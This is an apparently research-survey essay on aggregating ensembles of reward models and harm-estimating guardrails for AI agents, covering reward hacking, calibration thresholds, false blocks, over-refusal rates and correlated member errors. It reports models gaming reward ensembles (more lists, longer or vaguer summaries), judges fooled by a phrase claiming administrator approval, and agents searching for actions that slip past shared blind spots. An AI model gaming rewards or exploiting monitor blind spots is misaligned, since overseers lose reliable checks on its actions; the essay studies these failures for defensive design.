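Some reward hacking survived in every ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes that reinforcement learning produced and that all the members scored as improvements:

- About half of the assistant's answers became lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, whether people had preferred them or not.
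- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- On the third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became much shorter.
- Those summaries also left out most specific numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers tracked these changes in ensembles that used the mean, but using the minimum could not have prevented them. If five members each score a list 1 to 2 points too high, the lowest score is still at least 1 point too high. Subtracting the standard deviation also does little if their errors are similar. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning pushes answers far from the training data, where all the members can be wrong in the same direction.

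According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), when the scores of M reward models are averaged and their errors average out to zero, the shortfall from the best achievable result shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. Four times as many models would halve it. If the models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the result closer to what that bias favours.

Using models from different developers does not fully solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems by maximising the average approval of four evaluators: itself and models from three other developers. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell with further training while the evaluators' average score kept rising. The experiment used only the mean, and using the minimum instead might have delayed the decline.

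### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Yu and colleagues avoid them because good reward models are too expensive to train. They instead use one reward model and subtract a penalty from its score for unusual answers. To compute the penalty, they train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features for typical answers. The penalty is the network's squared error, which is larger for unusual answers.

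They tested this with best-of-n selection on three sets of reasoning problems, with n up to 512. The small network learned only from GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, so the harder MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard show how well the penalty works on unfamiliar problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
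|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced reward hacking, but only when it was fairly strong. On GSM8K with 512 answers, accuracy was 72.5% when the penalty made up a fifth of the combined score and 81.0% when it made up four fifths. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best.

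Part of this gain may come from formatting. The problems required the final answer in a fixed format, and the reward model often gave higher scores to long solutions that ignored it. Because most typical answers followed the format, penalising unfamiliar answers would remove many that did not. A guardrail may not get the same benefit, since a harmful command can look ordinary.

Unlike a measure of disagreement, the method can flag an unusual case even when every member of an ensemble would make the same mistake. But an unfamiliar action is not necessarily harmful, so a guardrail that treated unfamiliarity as harm could block a lot of useful new work.

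### The minimum in preference optimisation

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, but it can over-optimize and make answers worse. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a worst-case ensemble called PEPO. PEPO divides the comparisons into separate parts and trains one member on each. To write an answer, it takes the lowest probability any member gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

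Suppose three members give one token probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.02, and another token 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25. The first token has the higher mean, 0.37 to 0.28. Using the minimum instead makes the second token 12.5 times as likely as the first, because one member gives the first a probability of only 0.02.

Under ordinary DPO, the quality of the answers rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped. With enough ensemble members, PEPO's quality rose and stayed high. Its best win rate against the original model, as scored by a judge model, was 76.1% for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model. The better of two other pessimistic methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Barla and colleagues did not test an ensemble that averages the same members, so these results support PEPO as a whole but don't show that the minimum is better than the mean.

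Their other tests suggest that a strict minimum is too cautious. In a version that accepts or rejects whole answers, the system using the minimum rejected almost everything as training went on. It often reached the limit of about 16 attempts per answer, and an evaluation took around 80 hours. Using the mean minus 0.1 standard deviations, the system accepted about 80% of attempts, and an evaluation took around 4 hours. To keep its theoretical guarantee, this version would have to subtract √(M − 1) standard deviations, the same multiple that a penalised mean needs to match the maximum's guarantee. With three members that is 1.41 standard deviations, about 14 times the 0.1 that worked well.

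The theory also requires 32 members for 95% confidence in a simulation with 20 possible answers, but three worked best. Each member learns from a separate part of the data, so adding members leaves less data for each. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data and still found little improvement beyond four members.

### What carries over to harm estimates

The gap between the minimum and the mean should grow with the number of attempts an agent can make. Suppose one member badly overrates 1 answer in 1,000, and the others judge that answer correctly. A set of 64 answers has a 6% chance of including such an answer, while a set of 12,500 almost certainly does. The minimum protects against these isolated errors, but the mean may not. For a guardrail, the case for using the maximum harm estimate is therefore strongest when an agent can retry many times or when reinforcement learning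 trains it to get past the guardrail.

The mean is safer for harm probabilities than for reward scores. A reward score has no upper limit, so one faulty ensemble member can raise the mean by any amount. A harm estimate can't go below 0. If the correct estimate is 0.50 and the agent fools one of five members into giving 0, the mean only falls to 0.40. With a harm threshold of C = 0.10, the agent has to fool four members to bring the mean down to the threshold, and all five to bring the maximum down to it. Fooling one member is enough to do this to the mean only when the correct estimate is already close to C, such as 0.12. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities removes this protection. With four estimates of 0.50 and one of 1 in a million, the average log-odds correspond to a probability of only 0.06.

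Label noise also affects harm estimates differently from reward comparisons. Randomly reversing a quarter of the comparisons shrinks the better answer's lead but usually leaves it ahead. When harm is rare, random errors mostly make harmless examples appear harmful. If annotators mislabel 1 action in 50, a kind of action that is truly harmful 0.1% of the time appears harmful about 2.1% of the time. All the members can learn this inflated rate, and at C = 0.01 every rule would then block the action. Disagreement caused by the noise would raise the maximum further. The finding that pessimism helps most with noisy labels therefore may not hold for harm estimates, and correcting the labels would be a better remedy.

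The benefit of diverse members probably carries over best, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. A designer with a limited budget may gain more from a few separately pretrained members than from many fine-tuned copies of one model.

The amount of reward hacking a test detects also depends on the evaluator. Eisenstein and colleagues found more of it with a judge that had not learned from the same human comparisons than with their larger reward model. A designer comparing the mean with the maximum should let an agent search for actions that pass each rule, then have people or a separately trained model check those actions for harm.

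## The cost in wrongly blocked actions

A test of that kind counts misses, but a designer also has to count false blocks, because a guardrail that blocks every action has no misses. Suppose that each of five members votes to block an action if its estimate is above C, and that each fails to vote against 20% of harmful actions and wrongly votes against 2% of harmless ones. If the members' errors are independent, we can work out by hand the error rates of any rule that blocks an action when at least k of the five vote to block it.

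If one vote is enough to block, a harmful action gets through only when all five members miss it, with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. A harmless action gets through only when no member votes against it, with probability 0.98⁵ = 0.904, so the rule blocks 9.6% of harmless actions.

If blocking takes two votes, the guardrail also misses harmful actions that get exactly one vote. That vote could come from any of the five members, so the miss rate rises by 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0064, to 0.0067. Harmless actions with exactly one wrong vote now get through. They make up 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ = 0.0922 of all harmless actions, so the false-block rate falls from 0.0961 to 0.0038.

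If blocking takes three votes, harmful actions with exactly two votes also get through. There are ten possible pairs of members, so this adds 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ = 0.0512 to the miss rate, bringing it to 0.058. The false-block rate falls by 10 × 0.02² × 0.98³ = 0.00376, to about 0.00008.

The table applies these rates to a million actions, of which one in a thousand is harmful.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-block rate | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are false |
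|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 20% | 2% | 200 | 19,980 | 96% |
| One of five | 0.03% | 9.6% | 0.3 | 95,983 | 99% |
| Two of five | 0.67% | 0.38% | 7 | 3,839 | 79% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 0.008% | 58 | 78 | 8% |

About 99% of the actions blocked under the one-of-five rule, which takes the maximum, are harmless, mainly because harmful actions are so rare. If one action in ten were harmful, only 46% of blocked actions would be harmless.

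Blocking an action on one vote instead of two prevents about 6.4 more harms per million actions but adds about 92,000 false blocks. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 14,400 times as bad as a false block. Moving from three votes to two is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 73 times as bad. The two-of-five rule is therefore the best of the three between those ratios, and it both misses fewer harms and wrongly blocks fewer actions than a single member does.

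These figures depend on the errors being independent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives limits that hold however the errors overlap. Under those limits, the one-of-five rule has a miss rate of at most 20% and a false-block rate between 2% and 10%.

### Comparing rules at the same false-block rate

The one-of-five rule has the lowest miss rate in the table, but it also blocks more harmless actions than any other rule. A fair comparison has to set every rule to the same false-block rate and then count the misses.

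A rule can look cautious merely because its numbers are high. If a designer doubles every harm estimate and leaves the threshold C alone, the guardrail blocks more actions, but doubling C as well restores every original verdict. Since raising C can cancel the effect of any rule that only inflates estimates, rules should be compared by which actions they rank as most dangerous. In the first example of the folder and the payment, the mean ranked the payment higher (0.15 against 0.096) and the maximum ranked the deletion higher (0.40 against 0.15). If we set C so that each rule blocks exactly one of the two, the mean blocks the payment and the maximum blocks the deletion. If only one of the actions is harmful, the better rule is the one that ranks it higher.

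A larger example shows when each rule does so. Suppose every member scores each action on an open-ended scale such as log-odds. Scores for harmless actions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and harm raises the average score by 2.9. With a suitable threshold, each member has the same error rates as before, 20% and 2%. In the next table, the threshold for each rule is set so that the rule blocks 1% of harmless actions.

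| Rule | Miss rate if the harm raises all five scores | Miss rate if it raises only one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum (one of five) | 2.9% | 49% |
| Two of five | 0.20% | 89% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 94% |
| Mean score | 0.002% | 85% |

The maximum is the worst rule in the middle column and by far the best in the right-hand one. Its miss rate of 0.03% in the earlier table came largely from blocking almost a tenth of all harmless actions. (Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds would give a lone high estimate more influence.)

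Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, to guardrails. Among all rules that use the same evidence and have the same miss rate, including ensembles, the one with the fewest false blocks ranks cases by how much more probable the evidence is if the action is harmful than if it is harmless. When harm raises all five scores equally and the errors are independent and normal, this ranking is the same as ranking by the mean, so the mean does best in the middle column. When only one member has learned about a hazard, the best ranking gives much more weight to high scores. A designer who doesn't know which situation is more common can't choose by theory and needs labelled examples of both.

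### Setting C from labelled examples

Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to choose a C that limits the average error rate, even if the harm estimates are poorly calibrated. Suppose a designer has 99 harmful actions that were not used in training, and wants the guardrail to miss at most 5% of harmful actions. The designer computes the aggregated estimate for each of the 99 and sets C to the fifth-lowest. The guardrail then blocks any action whose estimate is at or above C.

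If a new harmful action comes from the same source as the other 99, its estimate is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The action gets through only if its estimate is among the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. In general, with n harmful examples, C is the k-th lowest estimate, where k is the target miss rate times (n + 1), rounded down.

The method works with any rule, including the mean and the maximum. It does not limit false blocks, which depend on how well the rule ranks actions. A designer can also apply the method to harmless examples to give several rules the same false-block rate before comparing their misses.

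Harmful examples are often scarce. With fewer than 19 of them, k is 0 for a 5% target, and the only guardrail that meets the target is one that blocks everything. Ray tested 23 judge models on 97 harmless and 35 harmful instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, using half of the data at a time to set the threshold. At a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything. At 10%, a judge called Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. Long tasks need even more data. To keep the risk of a miss below 5% over 20 steps, the simplest method allows each step a 0.25% risk, which requires at least 399 harmful examples.

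Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use a different version for agents that operate mobile phones. They calibrate on harmless and harmful actions together, and choose the highest C for which

(harmful examples allowed + 1) / (all examples + 1) ≤ target

A limit on the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and allowed is a weak guarantee when harm is rare. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a guardrail that allows everything meets a 1% limit.

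Averages can also hide a danger concentrated in one place. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate fields of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient, the account and the text of a message. An attacker who changes the recipient can do far more damage than one who changes the text. Fields that set an action's target made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields could allow violations in about 8% of the target fields. In one test, the guardrail let through every target field that the attacker changed, but the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, below the 10% limit.

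The proposed solution is a separate threshold for each type of field, but this requires enough examples of each type. With n examples, the lowest limit on the violation rate that the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). No calibration set had more than 22 examples of credentials (passwords and similar secrets), so the best possible guarantee was about 4.3%, well above the intended 1%. For the target fields, which had enough data, the method kept violations at or below 0.3% but scored only 9.4% to 14.9% for useful work.

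### When deployment differs from the calibration data

The argument about the 100 places holds only if the new action is interchangeable with the calibration examples. If the 99 examples are all deletions and the agent starts making payments, harmful payments may get lower estimates than almost all of the deletions, and the 5% limit no longer applies.

*CRC-Screen* (2026), which applies the method to synthetic DNA orders, measured the size of this problem by leaving out one biological family at a time. The total variation distance between the calibration and test data, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two, was 0.19 to 0.44. A 5% limit could therefore rise to between 24% and 49% in the worst case. This difference weakened the guarantee more than the shortage of examples did.

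Reweighting can restore the guarantee if only the mix of cases has changed, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains. If payments are 10% of the calibration data and 50% of the agent's work, each payment example should count five times. Feng and colleagues propose such weights for phone apps that are more common in use than in the calibration data. But reweighting doesn't help with a new kind of action, because the calibration data has no examples of it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) recommends monitoring for such changes and recalibrating when they occur.

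An attacker can deliberately make harmful actions differ from those used for calibration. Ray took harmful instructions and added a short phrase claiming an administrator's approval. With a fixed threshold, this clearly raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. A guarantee calibrated on ordinary harmful actions would not have covered those cases.

### What current guards block

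A classifier's false-block rate doesn't show how many violations it misses. Llama-Guard-3-8B, the ready-made classifier that blocked many safe pairs in the earlier test, missed 15% of the violations and blocked 9% of the harmless calls in a set of tool calls that Ray put together by hand. On the AgentDojo instructions, its false-block rate was almost the same, at 10%, but it missed 46% of the violations. Its developers trained it to detect harmful content, and an instruction to send money to the wrong account can be politely worded.

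Researchers often measure over-refusal with XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about how not to "bomb" a school test. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares several guards on it. The paper gives false-block rates only for its own model, LR-GUARD, and for ARBITER, the model LR-GUARD learned from. The other rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall and the roughly 5-to-4 ratio of harmless to harmful prompts.

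| Guard | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| LR-GUARD | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| RLShield (Llama-3.1-8B) | 9.0% | about 3.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 20.0% | about 3.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 22.5% | about 6.8% |

Among the top four guards, those with less of one error have more of the other, so we can't tell from the table alone which is best. Llama Guard 4 is worse than all four on both errors, although it is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3.

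A rate of 4% may not hold outside the benchmark. The same version of LR-GUARD blocked 6% of harmless prompts in the test set that matched its training data and 40% in another, AEGIS2.0. Differences in how prompts were labeled safe or unsafe in the two datasets may explain part of the gap.

Guards for models that also accept images can wrongly refuse requests much more often. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, paired the harmless XSTest prompts with generated images and tested six guards on two models. Over-refusal rates ranged from 58% to 100%. One guard, QGuard, had no misses in the main test because it refused every request. Li and Zhan's own guard, which predicts whether the model's answer will be harmful instead of judging the request, had the lowest over-refusal rate on both models, but still refused 58% and 63% of the harmless prompts.

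### When blocking does harm

So far, the only loss from a false block has been the action's benefit, but inaction can also be dangerous, as with the hospital monitors. If the same harm has probability q when the guardrail blocks the action, the expected loss from blocking is qL. The guardrail should then block only when the estimated probability of harm from acting is above B/L + q.

A guardrail that uses a cautious estimate of the harm from acting should use an equally cautious estimate of the harm from not acting. Suppose an agent proposes to install a security update, with B/L = 0.01. The ensemble members' estimates of the probability of serious data loss have a mean of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.09 if the agent installs the update, and a mean of 0.05 and a maximum of 0.10 if it doesn't. If the guardrail uses the mean for both, it compares 0.03 with 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 and allows the update.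 If it uses the maximum for both, it compares 0.09 with 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and also allows the update. But if it uses the maximum for installing and the mean for not installing, it compares 0.09 with 0.06 and blocks the update, even though installing it is the safer choice.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, argue more broadly that a guardrail can create risk by what it blocks. A research tool might withhold a hypothesis that leads to a remedy, and a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar method that would have exposed a weakness. They support this with a theorem about policies that no algorithm can decide in every case, such as a ban on all programs that would ever perform a harmful action. If a model can produce any text, a guard that blocks everything such a policy forbids must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

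The theorem is weaker than it sounds because, as the paper acknowledges, it puts no lower limit on the average error rate, and the blocked outputs might all be worthless. The paper's examples are hypothetical. The argument is still a good reason to include the harm from blocking in the calculation instead of assuming it is zero. The paper also points out that a monitor can enforce some rules perfectly, such as a ban on a specific list of commands, if it can see and stop every command. A designer can use fixed rules for those cases and keep the ensemble for actions that need judgment.

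Blocking also changes what an agent does next. Ray ran a small agent on 949 AgentDojo tasks under attack, with and without a guardrail. A strict guardrail cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a further comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict guardrail and 5 succeeded only with it. Those 5 occurred because a blocked agent sometimes tried something else that served a different attack, but the guardrail clearly prevented more attacks than it caused. For a more lenient guardrail, the figures were 29 and 22, which are too close to show a benefit.

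Better forecasts of harm do not always help either. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave agents a model that predicts the consequences of each action. Consulting the model was optional in one version, while in another the model had to approve each action before the agent could proceed. The table gives scores out of 100 for the compulsory version on a benchmark of digital office work.

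| Agent | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, compulsory check | Completion, no forecasts | Completion, compulsory check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The compulsory check improved safety for all four agents here but used about six times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, the share that the agent completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM. Optional forecasts lowered the office safety score for two of the four agents. In some recorded runs, an agent treated a forecast of no risk as reassurance and went ahead without checking further.

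Zhao and colleagues also inverted the forecasts given to the Qwen agent. Its safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the real forecasts, but its completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a measure of completed work.

### Asking a person or gathering evidence

A guardrail can reduce the disruption from false blocks by referring flagged actions to a person, the usual alternative to stopping them, but people have limited time. In the example with a million actions, the one-of-five rule would send a reviewer about 97,000 cases, of which about one in 97 would be harmful. Reviewing them at a minute each would take around 1,600 hours. The two-of-five rule would send about 4,800 cases, which would take 81 hours, and about one in five would be harmful.

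Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may also start approving by habit. Suppose they wrongly approve 10% of harmful actions under the one-of-five rule but only 2% under the two-of-five rule. The total miss rates are then about 10% and 2.7%, so the stricter one-of-five rule lets more harm through. Amer and colleagues argue that human approval is responsible oversight only if the person has enough information, time and authority to refuse.

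Gathering more evidence often blocks fewer harmless actions. For the folder, the guardrail could look up which programs have opened it recently. Suppose it runs such a check whenever at least one member votes to block, and the check misses 0.5% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. If the check's errors are independent of the members' errors, the overall miss rate is 0.53% and the false-block rate is 0.19%, both lower than under the two-of-five rule. The check has to be this accurate because it can overrule all five members. If it missed 5% of harmful actions, the overall miss rate would be about 5%.

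The check itself must also be harmless, which is easy to ensure when it reads a log and harder when it tries out a payment. Zhao and colleagues tested actions in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system where mistakes have no real effect. Sandbox testing did slightly worse than ordinary forecasts on safety and task completion. The agent still broke rules, partly because a step that is safe alone can be part of an unsafe plan.

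Other fallbacks keep the useful part of an action. The system in *CORA* passes blocked actions to a second model, which chooses between asking the user, telling the agent to reconsider, and stopping. Rahman and colleagues replace only the suspicious field with a trusted value when one exists, so a payment could still go ahead with the account number the user originally gave. For the folder, the agent could move the files to an archive for a month instead of deleting them. If the billing program fails that night, somebody can put the files back, and the designer gains a labelled example for setting C.

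## When the members make the same mistakes

The low miss rates calculated earlier for five voting members, such as 0.03% when one vote is enough to block, depend on the members making errors independently. Suppose each member still misses 20% of harmful actions, but half of those misses are on actions that all five miss, perhaps because none of them learned that the billing program reads old folders.

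All five members miss the same 10% of harmful actions. Each member misses 20% in total, so it must also miss one in nine of the remaining 90%, and we can treat these misses as independent. The one-of-five rule then misses 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)⁵ of harmful actions, which is 10.0%. The two-of-five rule also misses harmful actions that get exactly one vote, which adds 0.90 × 5 × (8/9) × (1/9)⁴, or 0.06 percentage points.

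| Rule | Miss rate, independent errors | Miss rate, shared blind spot | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| One of five | 0.03% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Two of five | 0.67% | 10.1% | 0.38% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 11.0% | 0.008% |

The false-block rates are unchanged because the members still raise false alarms independently in this example. The maximum, which is the one-of-five rule, therefore still blocks 9.6% of harmless actions. In a million actions with a thousand harmful ones, it prevents only 0.6 more harms than the two-of-five rule but adds about 92,000 false blocks. It is the better rule only if a miss is more than about 151,000 times as bad as a false block, compared with 14,400 times when all errors are independent. With 100 members that share the blind spot, the maximum still misses 10% of harms but blocks 87% of harmless actions.

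### How many members an ensemble is worth

If the errors of M members have an average pairwise correlation of r, the effective number of members is:

M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

The effective number of members is how many independent members would give an equally reliable average. In the blind-spot example, any two members both miss 11.1% of harmful actions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent, so their correlation r is 0.44. The five members are therefore equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. Adding members with the same correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1/r, which is 2.25 here.

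The formula describes averages, so it can overstate how much protection the maximum provides. By the earlier arithmetic, when one vote is enough to block, 1.8 independent members would miss about 0.2^1.8, or 5.5%, of harms, but the true figure is 10.0%.

The maximum fails when every member misses a harm. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often that happens with three or more members. Suppose each of three members misses 20% of harms, and each pair misses 10% together. If each pair misses a different 10%, at least one member always catches the harm, so the maximum misses nothing. If all three miss the same 10%, the maximum misses 10%. The correlation is 0.375 for every pair in both cases. A rule that requires two of the three members to flag a harm would miss 30% of harms in the first case and 10% in the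 second, so a designer who knows only the correlations can't tell which rule is better.

Correlation between the members' errors also shrinks the margin that taking the maximum adds. Suppose an action's true probability of harm is 0.20, and five members estimate it with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
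| Standard deviation of the mean's error | 0.022 | 0.046 |
| Average gap between maximum and mean | 0.058 | 0.026 |
| Chance that even the maximum is too low | 3% | 29% |

The mean's typical error doubles, while the extra margin from taking the maximum falls by more than half. The maximum therefore adds the least margin when the members are most likely to be wrong together.

### Measurements on language models

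*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

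These percentages don't apply directly to guardrails. They cover only the cases where both models are wrong and don't measure how often that happens. Also, on a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always agree.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied probabilities, which are closer to harm estimates. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three developers, forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and the correlations were similar after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

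The correlation between the models' errors probably overstates how many mistakes they share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so an unpredictable outcome affects every forecaster's error in the same way. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses by starting from 0.5 and adding unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, even though they share no mistake. All three models overestimated how likely the events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

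Adding copies of the same model to an ensemble helps very little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone. Accuracy was about the same in markets with 5 to 40 copies.

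In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and used the majority answer of 100 people as the standard. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some items were ambiguous, so disagreeing with most people was not always a mistake. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

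The most relevant test for a harm check is in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of answers from a dataset of safety preferences. The paper also tested ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, on more general comparisons. The table compares these results with those of *SynthAVE* (Begin and Kohli, 2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops.

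| Study | Members | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety | 3 leading models | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, general | 10 judges from 5 small models | 0.21 | 3.5 |

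The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but none of these ensembles was worth even four independent members.

All the members of an ensemble can also fail together more often than the correlations suggest. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. That is only 17 problems, so the ratio is uncertain. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions, all the models failed on the same 12.7%. With a short list of options, some model in a large group will probably be right by luck. The same is true of yes-or-no harm checks, but a guardrail can't rely on lucky guesses, because guessing also blocks harmless actions.

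### Why the estimates alone can't measure shared risk

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* separates the members' errors into a part that changes the mean and a part that shows up as disagreement. If each member's error has variance σ², and r is again the average correlation:

variance of the mean's error = σ² × (1 + (M − 1)r) / M

expected disagreement = σ² × (M − 1)(1 − r) / M

The members' expected variance around their mean and the error variance of that mean always add up to σ², the error variance of a single member. So for members of a given accuracy, less disagreement means more error in the mean. With five members and independent errors, 80% of σ² appears as disagreement. If the errors have a correlation of r = 0.8, only 16% does, and the other 84% remains as error in the mean.

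A designer who sees little disagreement can't tell whether the members are accurate or wrong together, and the paper proves that no calculation on their estimates can distinguish the two cases. Suppose all five members put the probability of harm at 0.05. The true probability could be 0.05, or it could be 0.60, with every estimate 0.55 too low. The five estimates are the same in both cases, and so are their mean, maximum and disagreement. To tell the cases apart, the designer needs outside information or an assumption about the errors.

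Shared errors matter more when an agent can search for an action that gets past a fixed rule. Suppose the agent proposes whichever of K candidate actions has the lowest mean harm estimate. The mean understates that action's risk by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant error shared by all candidates, where v is the variance of the mean's error. With the errors in the table above, the limit for 100 candidates is 0.068 if the errors are independent and 0.139 if their correlation is 0.8. For 10,000 candidates, the limits are 0.096 and 0.197.

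This guarantee assumes that large errors are no more common than a normal distribution with variance v would allow. A rare blind spot can violate this assumption. If all the members estimate a 0.02 probability of harm for a certain kind of deletion when the true probability is 0.90, the agent only has to find that kind once. The assumption is also harder to justify if the agent learns from earlier verdicts, because it may learn to propose the actions that the members misjudge.

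The paper's remedy is to compare the ensemble with two outside measures of the truth. A single imperfect measure is not enough, because its own errors look like errors that all the members share. Using two measures with unrelated errors removes this effect but takes a lot of data. In a test with 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, the measured variance was typically about 0.017, while the allowance for the small sample was 0.61. Reducing the allowance to the size of the measured variance would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

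The paper also tested several aggregation rules with five judges, which chose among 32 answers to each of 120 problems. Choosing by the minimum score gave a correct answer to 13 problems, choosing by the mean gave a correct answer to 12, and no rule was clearly better than the mean. This is weak evidence, because the model that wrote the answers was right only about 3% of the time.

### Earlier evidence from engineering

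In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the result that most versions agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals show a missile threat. Every version passed 200 tests and then gave correct results on more than 99% of a million more. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of those million tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they failed independently.

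About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer after rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. An ensemble could have the same problem if its designer keeps the members that do best on a test set, because those members may all be wrong about cases missing from that set.

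Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Even the 0.03% miss rate of five independent members would be hard to confirm. For 95% confidence, a designer would have to test about 9,400 harmful examples and find none that all five missed.

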